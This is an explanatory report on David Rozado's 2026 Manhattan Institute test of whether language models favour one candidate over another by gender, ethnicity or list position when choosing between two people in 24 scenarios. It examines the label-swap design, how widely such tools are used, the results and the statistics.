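# The Manhattan Institute's 2026 test of how language models choose between two people

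## What is this report, and what does it ask?

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, by David Rozado, is a report on how large language models choose between two people. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, published it on 8 January 2026 as a web page and a 24-page PDF. A large language model (LLM, or "model" for short) is an AI system that is trained on text and answers written instructions; ChatGPT runs on one. Rozado had 20 models make 24 kinds of decision. Being chosen helps the person in half of them (a promotion, a mortgage, a place at an elite university) and harms the person in the other half (a layoff, an eviction, a deportation). He checked whether the choice changed with a candidate's gender, ethnicity or position as first or second in the list.

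In the favourable scenarios, most models picked women somewhat more often than men, 56.4% to 43.6% over all choices. In the unfavourable scenarios, the split was close to even. Ethnicity made little difference in either. In the favourable scenarios, the candidate listed first was also picked more often than the candidate listed second, by a slightly larger margin than women over men. In a press release published the same day, *New Report* (2026), the Manhattan Institute called the effects "measurable, albeit modest".

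### Prompts, correspondence experiments and two ideas of fairness

Developers build a language model by starting with random numbers and adjusting them until the system is good at predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection, mostly from the internet. They then train it on examples of good answers so that it follows instructions instead of just continuing a text. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers. In one of Rozado's templates, the prompt first gives the model the role of an editor at a leading newspaper. Two op-eds follow, each with the author's name and gender at the top, and the model has to return the name of the author whose piece is more suitable for publication. The model has no other information about the two candidates and no memory of earlier pairs.

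The method is adapted from the correspondence experiment, also known as an audit study. Researchers send employers applications that are identical except for the name, and compare how often each kind of name gets a good response. Since only the name differs, it must be the cause of any difference in responses. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), an article from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, mentions one experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms.

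Jung (2025) used the same method in *Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?*, showing 720 loan officers in Egypt past applications for small business loans with the applicants' names assigned at random. The officers approved the same application 6.2% more often if it had a man's name. Most of the gap came from weak loans, such as those that later defaulted or whose applicants had low credit scores, so Jung describes the bias as generosity towards men rather than harshness towards women.

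In *Auditing the Use of Language Models*, Gaebler and colleagues (2024) studied how to use the method to check language models for race and gender bias in settings like hiring. Rozado places his own work in the same line of research. His *The Strange Behavior of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) starts from the earlier résumé experiments on human employers.

An employer who received the same résumé twice under two names might notice, but a model starts afresh with every prompt. Rozado could therefore show each pair of documents twice, with the gender or ethnicity labels exchanged the second time (a label swap). The two documents in a pair are different texts, and the swap evens out their quality between the groups. Unlike a correspondence experiment on employers, which can record whether an actual firm responds to an applicant, his test recorded only answers about invented people, in documents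 that language models had written.

Fairness has two meanings here, and they can conflict. Individual fairness means treating people with the same relevant record alike, whatever their group. A lender violates it if changing only "male" to "female" on an application alters the decision. Group fairness means that outcomes are equal across groups. A university that admits men and women at equal rates meets this standard, even if it had to treat similar applicants differently to do so.

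Rozado says the aim is to explore which of these two views prevails in the design of current AI systems. The experiment seems better suited to the narrower question of whether the label changes the choice. Because of the swap, the men and women in the test have exactly the same set of records. A model that ignored gender would therefore pick women half the time, but so would a model built to produce equal outcomes, so a result of 50% would not distinguish between them. A result of 56% fails both standards, unless the reader counts a deliberate advantage for a historically disadvantaged group as a kind of group fairness. Rozado does list corrective justice and affirmative action under that heading.

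### Author and publisher

Rozado is an associate professor at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand. His background is in computer science and computational social science, according to the biography he supplied for *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, a page on Manifund, where researchers seek funding. Most of his earlier work on language models concerns their politics. He gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests for a Manhattan Institute (2023) brief. His larger study, in *PLOS ONE* in 2024, used 11 tests and 24 models. A significant majority of the models gave answers that the tests rated as left of centre, according to Scimex's *Who would AI vote for?*

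Rozado also criticised that approach in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), arguing that making a model pick from a fixed set of answers does not reflect how people normally use one. A similar objection could apply to a test in which the model must name one of two people.

The 2026 report builds directly on his résumé study, a May 2025 preprint later published in *PeerJ Computer Science*. He gave 22 models pairs of résumés, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, and asked them to pick the better-qualified candidate. All 22 picked the woman more often, as he recounted in City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine. The 2026 report extends the design from hiring to two dozen other decisions, and adds ethnicity and bad outcomes.

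The institute has taken clear positions on the politics of this subject. Rufo, Shapiro and Beienburg (2023) drafted a model law for the institute that would bar public universities from funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) offices or officers. In the same brief, the Manhattan Institute (2023) called for an end to mandatory diversity training and "identity-based preferences". A year later, City Journal reported that the institute had advised political leaders on such legislation, most notably Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, and that Florida, Texas and Tennessee had passed laws abolishing or restricting DEI.

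Robert VerBruggen, a fellow at the institute, argued for colourblind civil rights rules and selection on merit in *Fight Bias and Legalize Meritocracy* (2025). His approach includes continued efforts to fight bias against black Americans and other minorities and, in the words of the Manhattan Institute's press release, *New Report* (2025), "a serious reckoning with antiwhite and anti-Asian discrimination".

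A publisher's outlook affects which questions it pays to have answered, and a finding that machines favour women would interest an opponent of group preferences. The same is true of publishers with other commitments. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026), published in October, argues that AI systems learn from an unequal past and amplify bias against women. Someone who followed only one of the two institutes would get a lopsided picture.

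The numbers could be right whatever the publisher's outlook, and there are some reasons to trust them. Rozado released the 1,200 documents he used, along with every prompt and answer, so others can check his counts. He describes the gender effect as small. He also recommends that organisations track outcomes by group, which is unexpected in a report from a publisher that campaigns for colourblindness.

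The January 2026 report has drawn almost no visible press coverage or published criticism outside the institute's own pages. The résumé study got more attention. For instance, Pirate Wires' *AI Shows Bias Against Men in Hiring, Study Finds* contrasted the study's result with warnings from UN Women and UNESCO about AI's bias against women.

### Do organisations use language models for such decisions?

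According to the institute's press release, organisations increasingly use models to support decisions about promotions, layoffs and loans. Rozado is more careful in the report, writing that AI systems "may be increasingly entrusted" with such decisions. He also writes that several organisations already use models to analyse résumés, but the evidence in his endnote is thin. It cites the web pages of three companies that offer recruiting or software services, and a paper from a student engineering conference. Better evidence exists for 2025 and 2026, but it is patchy and differs a lot between kinds of decision.

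*Half of managers use AI to determine who gets promoted and fired* reports an online poll of 1,342 US managers that Resume Builder, a vendor, commissioned in June 2025. About 65% of the managers used AI at work, and 94% of those used it for decisions about the people who report to them. Of that last group, 77% used it for promotions and 66% for layoffs, or roughly 47% and 40% of all the managers polled. More than a fifth of the managers who used AI to manage people let it decide without human input often or all the time. ChatGPT was the main tool for 53% of AI users, so the poll concerns language models much like the ones Rozado tested.

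These figures are probably best read as an upper bound. Resume Builder is a career website, as Fortune's *Your manager might be asking AI whether or not they should fire you* (2025) notes, and it gains from headlines like this one. Using AI to "determine" a promotion could also mean anything from tidying up a written review to asking the AI whom to promote. The published results do not show whether managers asked AI to compare two employees or asked about each one separately.

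The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* uses a firmer survey, of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, but covers a much broader subject. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one software tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. These tools include programs that draw up work schedules, and they need not involve AI. The tools closest to promotion and dismissal were less common. Across all six countries, 23% of managers reported tools that reward good performance, and 14% reported tools that penalize poor performance.

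In July 2026, Tech Brew reported on a lawsuit by Meta employees who claim that the company scored their productivity from their computer activity and used the scores to decide whom to lay off. If true, this is a case of individual scoring. The article does not mention a language model making the choice.

The most direct evidence is on loans, at least for Europe, and it suggests that banks there are not using language models to assess borrowers. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) summarises meetings between the European Central Bank's supervisors and 13 banks. Ten of the banks used AI for credit scoring, but none used generative AI (the family that includes language models) for it, citing development time, cost and trustworthiness. They relied on older machine learning techniques, and humans made the final decision except on small retail loans, which the banks often automate.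 The sample is small, and the banks described their own practice.

Broader evidence is consistent with this. The European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that 92% of EU banks use AI, and it lists credit scoring of individuals among the uses. Of the banks surveyed, 55% use general-purpose AI, the category that includes models like ChatGPT, in customer-facing work, most commonly for fraud alerts, call-centre support and answering customers' questions. These findings don't cover American lenders, who could be using AI differently.

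In hiring, the best evidence comes from records of a tool in use. Stanford HAI describes a study of 4 million real applications to 150 employers, all screened by one vendor's machine learning models. The models labelled each application "recommend" or "do not recommend" and sent the label to the employer. Unlike the models in Rozado's test, they did not choose between two applicants.

The use of language models in government decisions is the hardest to confirm. *When Machines Discriminate*, from the civil rights coalition the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, lists AI systems that flag people for suspected benefits fraud, surveil immigrant communities and make recommendations on bail and sentencing. The list covers all kinds of AI, not only language models. There does not seem to be good public evidence that an agency has asked a language model which of two asylum seekers to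 admit or which of two suspects to arrest.

Where the procedure is known, the systems in use mostly assess people one at a time. In Rozado's pairwise test, the model sees two candidates together and must name one. This probably most resembles informal use, such as a manager asking a chatbot which of two plausible employees to promote. Nobody appears to have measured how often that happens. Its frequency affects how far his results apply in practice, because in the résumé study the advantage for women appeared when models compared two candidates and was much closer to zero when they rated each résumé alone.

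## How was the test set up?

These are Rozado's 24 scenarios, 12 favourable and 12 unfavourable:

| Favourable (good to be picked) | Unfavourable (bad to be picked) |
| --- | --- |
| Promotion at work | Layoff |
| Lease on a rental property | Eviction |
| Asylum | Deportation |
| Vote in an election | Loss of a political debate |
| Publication of an op-ed | Removal of a social media post |
| Place at an elite university | Main blame for a conflict at school |
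| Seat on a board | Responsibility for a failed project |
| Venture capital funding | Budget cut for one's department |
| Mortgage | Relocation for work |
| The only available donor organ | Arrest |
| Priority in medical triage | Harsher criminal sentence |
| Primary custody of a child | Fault in a relationship dispute |

The first four rows pair near-opposite decisions, but most of the others do not. The two halves therefore differ both in subject and in whether being picked is good, and either could explain a difference in their results. Even promotion and layoff use separate sets of documents. A stricter comparison would have used the same two personnel files for both, asking whom to promote in one prompt and whom to lay off in another.

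A favourable outcome also doesn't always go to the "better qualified" person. The donor organ should go to the patient with the more urgent medical report, so a model that picks the woman is rating her as sicker. Some of the unfavourable outcomes are mild. A budget cut affects a department more than its manager, and some employees might be glad to relocate.

### Documents and labels

Language models wrote 50 documents for each scenario, or 1,200 in all, including application letters, medical reports, managers' memos and police reports. To keep the documents from coming out alike, Rozado used ten models and varied the content within each scenario. The op-eds, for instance, cover five topics: the future of AI, technology in education, climate change, social media and mental health awareness. With ten models and five topics, each model probably wrote one op-ed on each topic. Rozado also picked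 a random temperature for each document. Temperature controls how much chance goes into a model's choice of words, and one of the ten models, OpenAI's o4-mini, does not have that setting.

The other nine models that wrote documents were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, V3 and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Grok 3 from xAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, and Llama 4 Maverick from Meta. Rozado describes the ten as a top-performing subset of the 20 models he tested. Half of the tested models therefore judged a pool of documents that included some of their own. A model might well prefer its own prose, but that could not produce a preference for women here, as the worked example below shows.

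The documents had no labels until the last step, when Rozado added two lines to the top of each. In the gender experiments, these lines gave a name and "male" or "female". He drew first names at random from lists of 200 men's names and 200 women's names, and used one list of 200 surnames for both so that surnames couldn't favour either gender. In the ethnicity experiments, the second line said black, white, Asian or Hispanic. Each group had its own lists of the 200 most common first names and surnames, based on US data.

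The gender test isolates its variable better than the ethnicity test does. In the ethnicity test, most first names still reveal a gender, and Rozado's appendix doesn't mention matching the two candidates on it. If the groups' lists had different shares of women's names, a gender preference could look like an ethnic one. When the models had only names to go on, they picked women 54.1% of the time in the favourable scenarios. If one list had 55% women's names and another 45%, a model with that gender preference and no ethnic preference would pick the first group about 50.4% of the time. This effect is small, but the ethnicity differences in the results are small as well.

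Rozado did six runs. He ran the gender and ethnicity tests on both the favourable and the unfavourable scenarios, then repeated both tests on the favourable scenarios without the explicit gender or ethnicity field, leaving only the name as a hint.

### From prompt to recorded choice

In each run, each model made 100 choices per scenario, seeing 50 pairs of documents twice each. There were only 50 documents, so each appeared in two pairs on average. Rozado doesn't explain in the appendix how he formed the pairs. He probably did so at random, the method he described in his résumé study, *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026).

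Every choice began with a fresh prompt. For the choices, unlike for the writing, Rozado left the temperature at each provider's default, as a company would if it connected a model to its software and didn't change the settings. Chance therefore plays some part in each answer, and a model might pick the other person if given the same prompt again.

Models often answer with a long justification instead of just a name, so Rozado used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to extract the chosen person's name from each answer. Refusals to choose and names that didn't exactly match either candidate's counted as invalid.

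Using a model to read the answers could also introduce errors. In the résumé study, where an older small model did the same job, Rozado checked a subset of the extracted names by hand and was confident that the vast majority were right. He doesn't report such a check for the 2026 test. Still, picking out the name from a paragraph that recommends someone is an easy task for a language model. Errors could create a false preference only if they favoured one gender. Random errors would make a real preference look weaker, since they would move some choices from the more popular group to the less popular one.

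The number of choices in one run follows from the design:

20 models × 12 scenarios × 50 pairs × 2 presentations = 24,000

In the favourable gender run, 23,983 of the 24,000 answers were valid. Rozado gives the invalid share as about 0.01%, but 17 out of 24,000 is 0.07%. The slip doesn't matter for the results, because even if all 17 invalid answers had gone to the same gender, its share would have changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

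The unfavourable gender run had only nine invalid answers, so the models named someone for arrest, deportation or a longer sentence in practically every case. If all six runs were the same size, the test included about 144,000 choices.

### One pair of op-eds, shown twice

Suppose the newspaper prompt, which is the example in Rozado's appendix, presents an op-ed about climate change followed by one about social media. In the first presentation, the climate piece is attributed to Emily Carter, female, and the social media piece to James Walker, male. (The names are made up for this example.) In the second presentation, the op-eds stay in the same order but the names and genders are swapped, so the climate piece is attributed to James Walker and the social media piece to Emily Carter.

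Here is how four very simple models would choose:

| Rule the model follows | First presentation | Second presentation | Women : men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick the climate piece, because it is better | Emily | James | 1 : 1 |
| Pick whichever piece comes first | Emily | James | 1 : 1 |
| Pick the woman | Emily | Emily | 2 : 0 |
| Pick the man | James | James | 0 : 2 |

Only a model that responds to the label departs from an even split. The same holds for models that are less rigid. Say that a model picks the climate piece with probability *x*, for any mixture of reasons: it is better written, the topic is more appealing, it comes first, or the model wrote it. If the label makes no difference, *x* is the same in both presentations. Emily then wins with probability *x* in the first and 1 − *x* in the second, and her average is

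(*x* + 1 − *x*) / 2 = 1/2

no matter how large *x* is. With *x* = 0.8, for example, she wins 80% of the time and then 20%, which averages to 50%. If being a woman adds six percentage points to a candidate's chances in both presentations, she wins 86% and then 26% of the time, which averages to 56%. The climate piece's large advantage drops out and the six points remain.

Showing each pair twice, with the labels swapped, gives women and men the better document once each. If each pair were shown only once, with labels assigned at random, women might by chance get the better document in 28 of a scenario's 50 pairs. A model that always picked the better document would then choose women 56% of the time and look biased, even though it had ignored gender. Using more pairs would reduce this effect of chance, but the swap removes it from every pair.

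In its press release, the Manhattan Institute calls the candidates "matched candidate pairs", but the swap matches only the groups, so the two people in a pair may still differ.

The texts also have to avoid revealing a person's gender, which is harder in some scenarios. A social worker's report about a child's parents, for example, would naturally refer to a mother or a father. In the résumé study, Rozado instructed the writing models to leave out names and gender cues, and he probably did something similar here. If a "he" was left in by mistake, it would appear in the same document under both labels, so it might confuse a model or weaken the label's effect but would not favour women or men overall.

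### What the swap does with order

The test also balances the order of the candidates. The texts stay in place while the labels swap, so each gender comes first once. A preference for the first candidate therefore helps both genders equally, and the table's second row shows the extreme case. The models did tend to favour the first candidate, but this cannot explain why they chose women more often.

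Position bias could be a reason the models didn't choose women even more often. A model that always picked the first person would choose men and women equally often, however the labels would otherwise have affected its choice. Large differences between documents can hide a preference in the same way. The swap is therefore very good at preventing the test from finding a preference that isn't there, but less good at measuring how strong a model's preference would be if nothing else affected the choice.

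Keeping the texts in place also makes it impossible to tell from one pair whether a model that chose the climate piece twice did so because of the writing or the position. In the table, the model that picks the better piece and the model that picks the first piece give exactly the same answers. Rozado estimated the order effect afterwards by counting how often the first candidate won across all pairs. That works if the documents were ordered at random, since first-listed documents would then be no better than second-listed ones on average. Showing every pair two more times with the texts in reverse order would have separated position from quality within each pair, but would have doubled the number of prompts.

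### What the design leaves out

Rozado considers the artificial documents one of the main limitations. Real documents have messier formatting and informal cues, and men and women may describe their achievements slightly differently. A model could react to such differences, but the swap excludes them by design. The test therefore isolates the effect of the label, which is only one way gender could affect a real decision.

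The test also reveals little about how models choose between candidates of clearly unequal merit. In the résumé study, Rozado noted that similar prompts had produced closely matched résumés. He defended this by saying that employers usually end up choosing between a few similar finalists, which seems right for hiring. The 2026 documents were produced in much the same way, although triage notes can probably vary more in urgency than résumés for a given job vary in quality. A label that changes which of two similar op-eds a model picks might have no effect when one of them is plainly bad. Testing this would require pairs with a known gap in quality, with the woman stronger in some and the man stronger in others.

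The op-ed prompt contains no criteria for what makes a piece "suitable", whereas the résumé study gave models a job description to compare the candidates against. Without criteria, irrelevant details could have more influence on the choice, though the design doesn't test this. The prompt also doesn't offer the option of calling the two candidates equal, so a model that found no difference between them would still have to name one.

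The test covers only gender, as male or female, and ethnicity, as one of four groups. It leaves out age and disability. Disability at least seems to affect language models' choices. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations and found that they penalised disabled candidates. Rozado also varied gender and ethnicity in separate experiments, so his results can't show whether models treat black women differently from white women, or whether the advantage for women is the same in every ethnic group.

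### How old are the models?

The newest of the ten writing models is Claude Sonnet 4, whose version number is dated 14 May 2025. The oldest dated version is GPT-4o from August 2024. The Gemini 2.5 Pro preview is from early May 2025, and Google's *Model versions* dates the finished product to 17 June 2025. So these were leading models when Rozado ran the test, but by December 2026 even the newest was more than a year and a half old.

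Several of the models used in the test are no longer available or soon won't be. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 June 2026, and its current models go up to Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *Model release notes* give 13 February 2026 as the date for removing GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from ChatGPT. Developers can still use the first two through OpenAI's programming interface, but OpenAI plans to shut both down on 14 January 2027, along with GPT-4.1 mini, which read the answers. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all three.

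This makes the experiment hard to repeat exactly. Anyone with enough computing power can still run the DeepSeek and Llama models, because their developers published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). For the other models, researchers can count Rozado's published answers again but will increasingly be unable to collect new ones. Anthropic lists this loss of access for comparative studies as a downside of retiring models. It has also dropped the temperature setting from the newest version of its interface, so the document-writing step would have to change for its current models.

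The Grok 3 results are the most likely to mislead someone who reruns the original code. A request for a retired Claude model fails with an error message, but requests for Grok 3 now go to Grok 4.3 automatically, as xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* explains. A rerun could therefore produce a full set of answers labelled "grok-3" that came from Grok 4.3.

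## What did the models choose?

The models picked women more often than men when selection was good for the person, and split almost evenly when it was bad. Ethnicity mattered less overall. These are Rozado's results for the six runs:

| Scenarios | Label | Gender runs | Ethnicity runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favourable | Field and name | Women 56.4%, men 43.6% | Slightly lower share for white candidates |
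| Favourable | Name only | Women 54.1%, men 45.9% | Roughly equal shares |
| Unfavourable | Field and name | Women 48.7%, men 51.3% | No significant difference in any model |

### Gender

In the favourable scenarios, most of the 20 models picked women significantly more often than men, by a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. The gap was also significant in ten of the 12 scenarios. These included child custody, where an old stereotype favours mothers, but also venture capital and board seats, where the usual worry is bias against women. The two exceptions, triage and the donor organ, were both medical. If the models split those two evenly, they must have picked women in about 57.7% of the other choices.

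Without the gender field, women's lead over men shrank from 12.8 to 8.2 percentage points, so about two thirds of it remained. Rozado calls the decrease slight and thinks the names probably still indicated gender. In its press release, the Manhattan Institute says disparities are "greatly decreased or eliminated entirely" without such cues, which fits the ethnicity results but overstates the change for gender.

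In the unfavourable scenarios, almost no single model showed a significant difference. Overall, the models chose men just over half the time, which favours women because being chosen is harmful here. The only scenario with a significant gap of its own was a relationship dispute, in which the models more often blamed the man. That scenario could account for the whole overall difference if the models blamed the man in about 66% of the disputes and split the other 11 scenarios exactly evenly.

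In an earlier study, *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024), Levy, Adler and colleagues described disagreements between married partners about issues such as childcare or money, and asked 13 models which partner was right. Here too, all 13 models sided with women more often than with men. The published scores imply that the woman won about 55% to 82% of disputes against a man, depending on the model. For GPT-4o, which Rozado also tested, the figure was about 60%.

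Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, wrote first-person accounts of misconduct and varied the narrator's gender. In accounts of intimate relationships, ten models put full blame on male narrators an average of 23 percentage points more often than on female ones. In public conflicts, such as taking credit for a colleague's work, the gap was about 6 points. The relationship accounts also switched the partner's gender, so sympathy for a female victim could explain part of the larger gap. In Rozado's relationship scenario, blaming the man likewise means siding with the woman. The same is true of his school conflict, but it showed no significant difference.

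### The gap in pairs per 100

Over a pair's two presentations, before and after the label swap, either the woman wins both times, the man wins both times, or each wins once. Let *W* be the share of pairs in which the woman wins both times and *M* the share in which the man does. Women get every choice in the *W* pairs, none in the *M* pairs and half in the rest:

women's share = *W* + (1 − *W* − *M*) / 2 = 1/2 + (*W* − *M*) / 2

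Rearranging this gives

*W* − *M* = 2 × women's share − 1

A share of 0.564 gives a result of 0.128. This means that in every 100 pairs, the models chose the woman both times in about 13 more pairs than they chose the man both times. When they had only names to go on, the difference was about 8 pairs. In the unfavourable scenarios, it was about 3 pairs in the other direction, because the models chose the man for the bad outcome more often.

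This is a net figure. The models might have picked the woman both times in 13 pairs and the man both times in none, or the woman in 40 and the man in 27. Chance raises both numbers, since a model that chose at random would pick the woman both times in about 25 pairs out of 100 and the man both times in another 25. Rozado doesn't report the two numbers separately, but anyone could count them in the answers he released.

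*Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (Liu, Yu and Liu, 2026) reports enough detail to show how much a net figure can leave out. In its dilemmas, a man and a woman each propose a different decision, and the researchers then swap the genders. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B chose the woman's proposal both times in 9.3 cases out of 100 and the man's in 0.1. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers were 6.7 and 3.0. The swap changed the decision about equally often in both models, but the net figure is about 9 for Qwen and less than 4 for Llama, because many of Llama's changes cancelled out.

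A woman competing against men with equally good documents would win about 56 times in 100 instead of 50.

### Ethnicity

The ethnicity test had four groups, so a model that ignored the label would give each about 25% of all choices. In the favourable scenarios with the ethnicity field, most individual models didn't differ significantly from 25%. When Rozado pooled all the models' choices, white candidates received slightly less than 25%. His test statistic implies their share was at least about 22.4%.

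Rozado calls the effect extremely small, which is fair for all the choices together, but it could be larger in the contests that included a white candidate. Each pair contained two of the four groups, so white candidates took part in about half of the contests, assuming that Rozado used the possible pairings about equally often. A share of 22.4% of all choices would then mean that they won about 45% of their contests, close to the 43.6% that men won against women. This estimate assumes that the other three groups had equal shares. If they didn't, white candidates won more than 45%.

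The gap disappeared without the ethnicity field, even though the models still favoured women when they had only names. An uneven mix of men's and women's names is therefore unlikely to have caused it. Names are probably also a weaker signal of ethnicity than of gender. The surname Johnson, for example, is common among both black and white Americans.

In the unfavourable scenarios, no single model showed a significant difference between ethnic groups. However, Rozado reports no test that pools the models for these scenarios, and the gap for white candidates in the favourable scenarios was too small to be significant in most single models. A gap of similar size in the unfavourable scenarios could have gone unnoticed.

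### Why is the gender gap smaller for bad outcomes?

Neither of two simple explanations accounts for the results on its own. If the models treated women's documents as slightly better than men's, they should have chosen the man in about 56% of the unfavourable scenarios. If they tended to name the woman whatever the question, they should have chosen the woman in about 56% of them. A mixture could produce the actual result, because the two tendencies would add up in the favourable scenarios and nearly cancel in the unfavourable ones. But with the right proportions, a mixture could fit almost any pair of results, so the fit is weak evidence that the models had both tendencies.

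Rozado reports the contrast without testing any explanation for it. The unfavourable documents may have differed more from each other than the favourable ones did. If one police report describes a burglary and the other a parking dispute, the choice is obvious and gender may not matter. The gender label could matter more in a choice between two competent op-eds. If so, the gap depends on how similar the two documents are, and using the same two personnel files for promotion and layoff should produce equally large gaps in opposite directions.

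Several results fit this. Neither medical scenario showed a significant gap, and both are favourable scenarios in which urgency may have settled many choices. The advantage of being listed first mostly disappeared in the unfavourable scenarios, as expected if choices there depended more on the documents. In Liu and colleagues' dilemmas, changing the genders altered 6.6% of decisions when the two values at stake were closely related and 5.9% when they were far apart.

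That difference is small, however, whereas Rozado's net figure fell from about 13 pairs in 100 to about 3. If gender matters only in close calls, and equally in all of them, close calls must be about a fifth as common in the unfavourable scenarios. That seems like a big drop for documents that similar models wrote in a similar way. The released answers could also help check this explanation. If the documents decided more of the unfavourable choices, the models should have stuck with the same document after the swap more often in those scenarios.

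Another possibility is that models are more careful about discrimination when they are about to harm someone. Some evidence suggests they can be careful. In *FairFund-Bench* (2026), 14 models divided money between people. When the comparison between groups was obvious, they often gave everyone the same amount. When the researchers disguised the comparison by also varying the people's situations, the gaps between groups were three to four times as large.

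But if an obvious comparison makes models careful, Rozado's explicit gender field should have reduced women's lead. Instead, the lead was larger with the field. Caution should also increase with the stakes. The results for triage and the donor organ fit that, but the models favoured women in asylum decisions, where the stakes are also high. Among the unfavourable scenarios, neither deportation nor being told to relocate showed a significant gap, though relocation is much milder. Liu and colleagues found that gender changed decisions slightly more often when the consequences were severe, such as permanent harm (6.8%), than when the decisions were routine (6.0%).

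Models may also have learned a human pattern that psychologists call the positive–negative asymmetry effect. In experiments with groups, people favour their own group more when they hand out good things than when they hand out bad ones, according to *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*. *The contributions of positive outgroup and negative ingroup evaluation to implicit bias* reports the effect for all the higher-status groups in its samples but only inconsistently for lower-status ones. If models picked up something similar from human writing, they should favour women when asked whom to promote and show little preference when asked whom to lay off, even with the same two files. However, the human effect is about favouring one's own group, and a language model has no gender, which weakens this explanation.

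Models have also favoured women in other tests, including on questions about harm. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) tested six decision models, which return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing a reply. Five gave women slightly more favourable answers on matters such as loans and visas. All six rated hurting a man to prevent a disaster as more acceptable than hurting a woman.

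In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) asked ten models whether it was acceptable to abuse a man, or a woman, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Six found abusing the man more acceptable. GPT-5.5's ratings averaged 6.10 for a man and 1.04 for a woman on a scale from 1 to 7. Bolzoni and Capraro compare this to "moral chivalry", people's tendency to protect women from harm. If the same tendency had driven Rozado's results, the models should have chosen men much more often for arrest, deportation and harsher sentences.

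The difference may come from how much other information the models had. The questions about violence give no information about the victim except gender, whereas Rozado's police reports describe what each suspect did. Gender also mattered little when the answer was clear, which fits the idea that it matters mostly in close calls. In Havinga's test, the gaps for harassment, abuse and torture were small when there was no catastrophe to prevent. Three of the models Bolzoni and Capraro tested gave the same extreme rating every time, so they showed no gap.

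The topic probably matters too. Across the ten models, Bolzoni and Capraro found an average gap of 2.13 points for abuse and 0.78 for torture. People often associate abuse with violence against women. Bolzoni and Capraro also cite a 2026 experiment by Lam and Mesch, in which several models recommended milder sentences for women who had committed violence against a partner, but not for women who had committed other offences. An effect of topic would help explain why the relationship dispute was the only unfavourable scenario with a significant gap.

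## How solid are the numbers?

Rozado reports each gap's statistical significance (how unlikely it would be by chance alone) and effect size (how big it is). Readers need both because, with about 24,000 choices per run, even a tiny gap can be significant. He also calculates significance on the assumption that the choices are independent, which is not quite true.

### Could the gaps be chance?

A model that ignored gender would pick women about half the time, give or take some luck. The standard error measures how much luck to expect. For a share *p* of *n* independent choices, it is

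√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.564 × 0.436 / 23,983) ≈ 0.0032

or about 0.32 percentage points. The z-score is the distance from 50%, counted in standard errors:

*z* = (0.564 − 0.5) / 0.0032 ≈ 20

Rozado reports 19.91, which differs only because of rounding. By convention, a result is significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens by chance one time in 20. The probability of getting a value as extreme as 19.91 by chance is below 10⁻⁸⁷. The same standard error gives a 95% confidence interval for women's share of about 55.8% to 57.0%.

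In the unfavourable scenarios, the models picked men 51.3% of the time (*z* = −4.06). This is also significant, but mainly because the sample is so large. The same split in 1,000 choices would give a *z* of about 0.8, which is not significant.

Rozado calls his test a "two-proportion z-test", which normally compares two separate samples, such as the approval rates of two banks. Here, women's and men's shares come from the same choices, so one share determines the other. His 2026 figures are still right as comparisons with 50%, but the main figure in the résumé study is not. Rozado reports a *z* of 33.99 for women's 56.9% of 30,690 choices, which is the result of counting each choice twice. Against 50%, it should be about 24. The résumé result is overwhelming either way, but the reported *z* is not comparable with the 19.91.

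The other figures for the favourable gender run are consistent with each other. For example, the odds of 1.29 (129 women picked for every 100 men) and their interval of 1.26 to 1.33 both follow from the share of women picked and the number of choices. The text contains two slips, neither of which changes a finding. Rozado gives the wrong share of invalid answers. He also writes that the models chose the first-listed candidate in 57.2% of cases "compared with 42.8% for male candidates", when he means candidates listed second.

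### Testing 20 models and 12 scenarios separately

If 20 models all ignored gender, on average one of them would still show a statistically significant gap at the 5% level by chance. To allow for this, Rozado used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is designed to keep false alarms to 5% of the significant results on average. It ranks the p-values (the probability of a gap at least that large by chance) from smallest to largest and gives each a limit. With 20 tests, the limit is 0.25% for the smallest, 0.5% for the next and so on up to 5% for the largest. The largest p-value within its limit counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones.

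Women's lead wasn't significant in the two medical scenarios. Each had about 2,000 choices, so women's share must have been between roughly 47.8% and 52.2%. That range is well below 56.4%, so the medical scenarios probably differ from the rest, at least with these documents.

The procedure corrects only for the number of tests. If the p-values are too small because the choices aren't independent, they are still too small afterwards.

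### What counts as a small effect?

For effect size, Rozado uses Cohen's *h*, a measure of the difference between two percentages:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

The formula stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a difference of a few points is easier to detect than near 50%. The published 0.26 comes from comparing women's 56.4% with men's 43.6%, while comparing 56.4% with 50% gives about 0.13.

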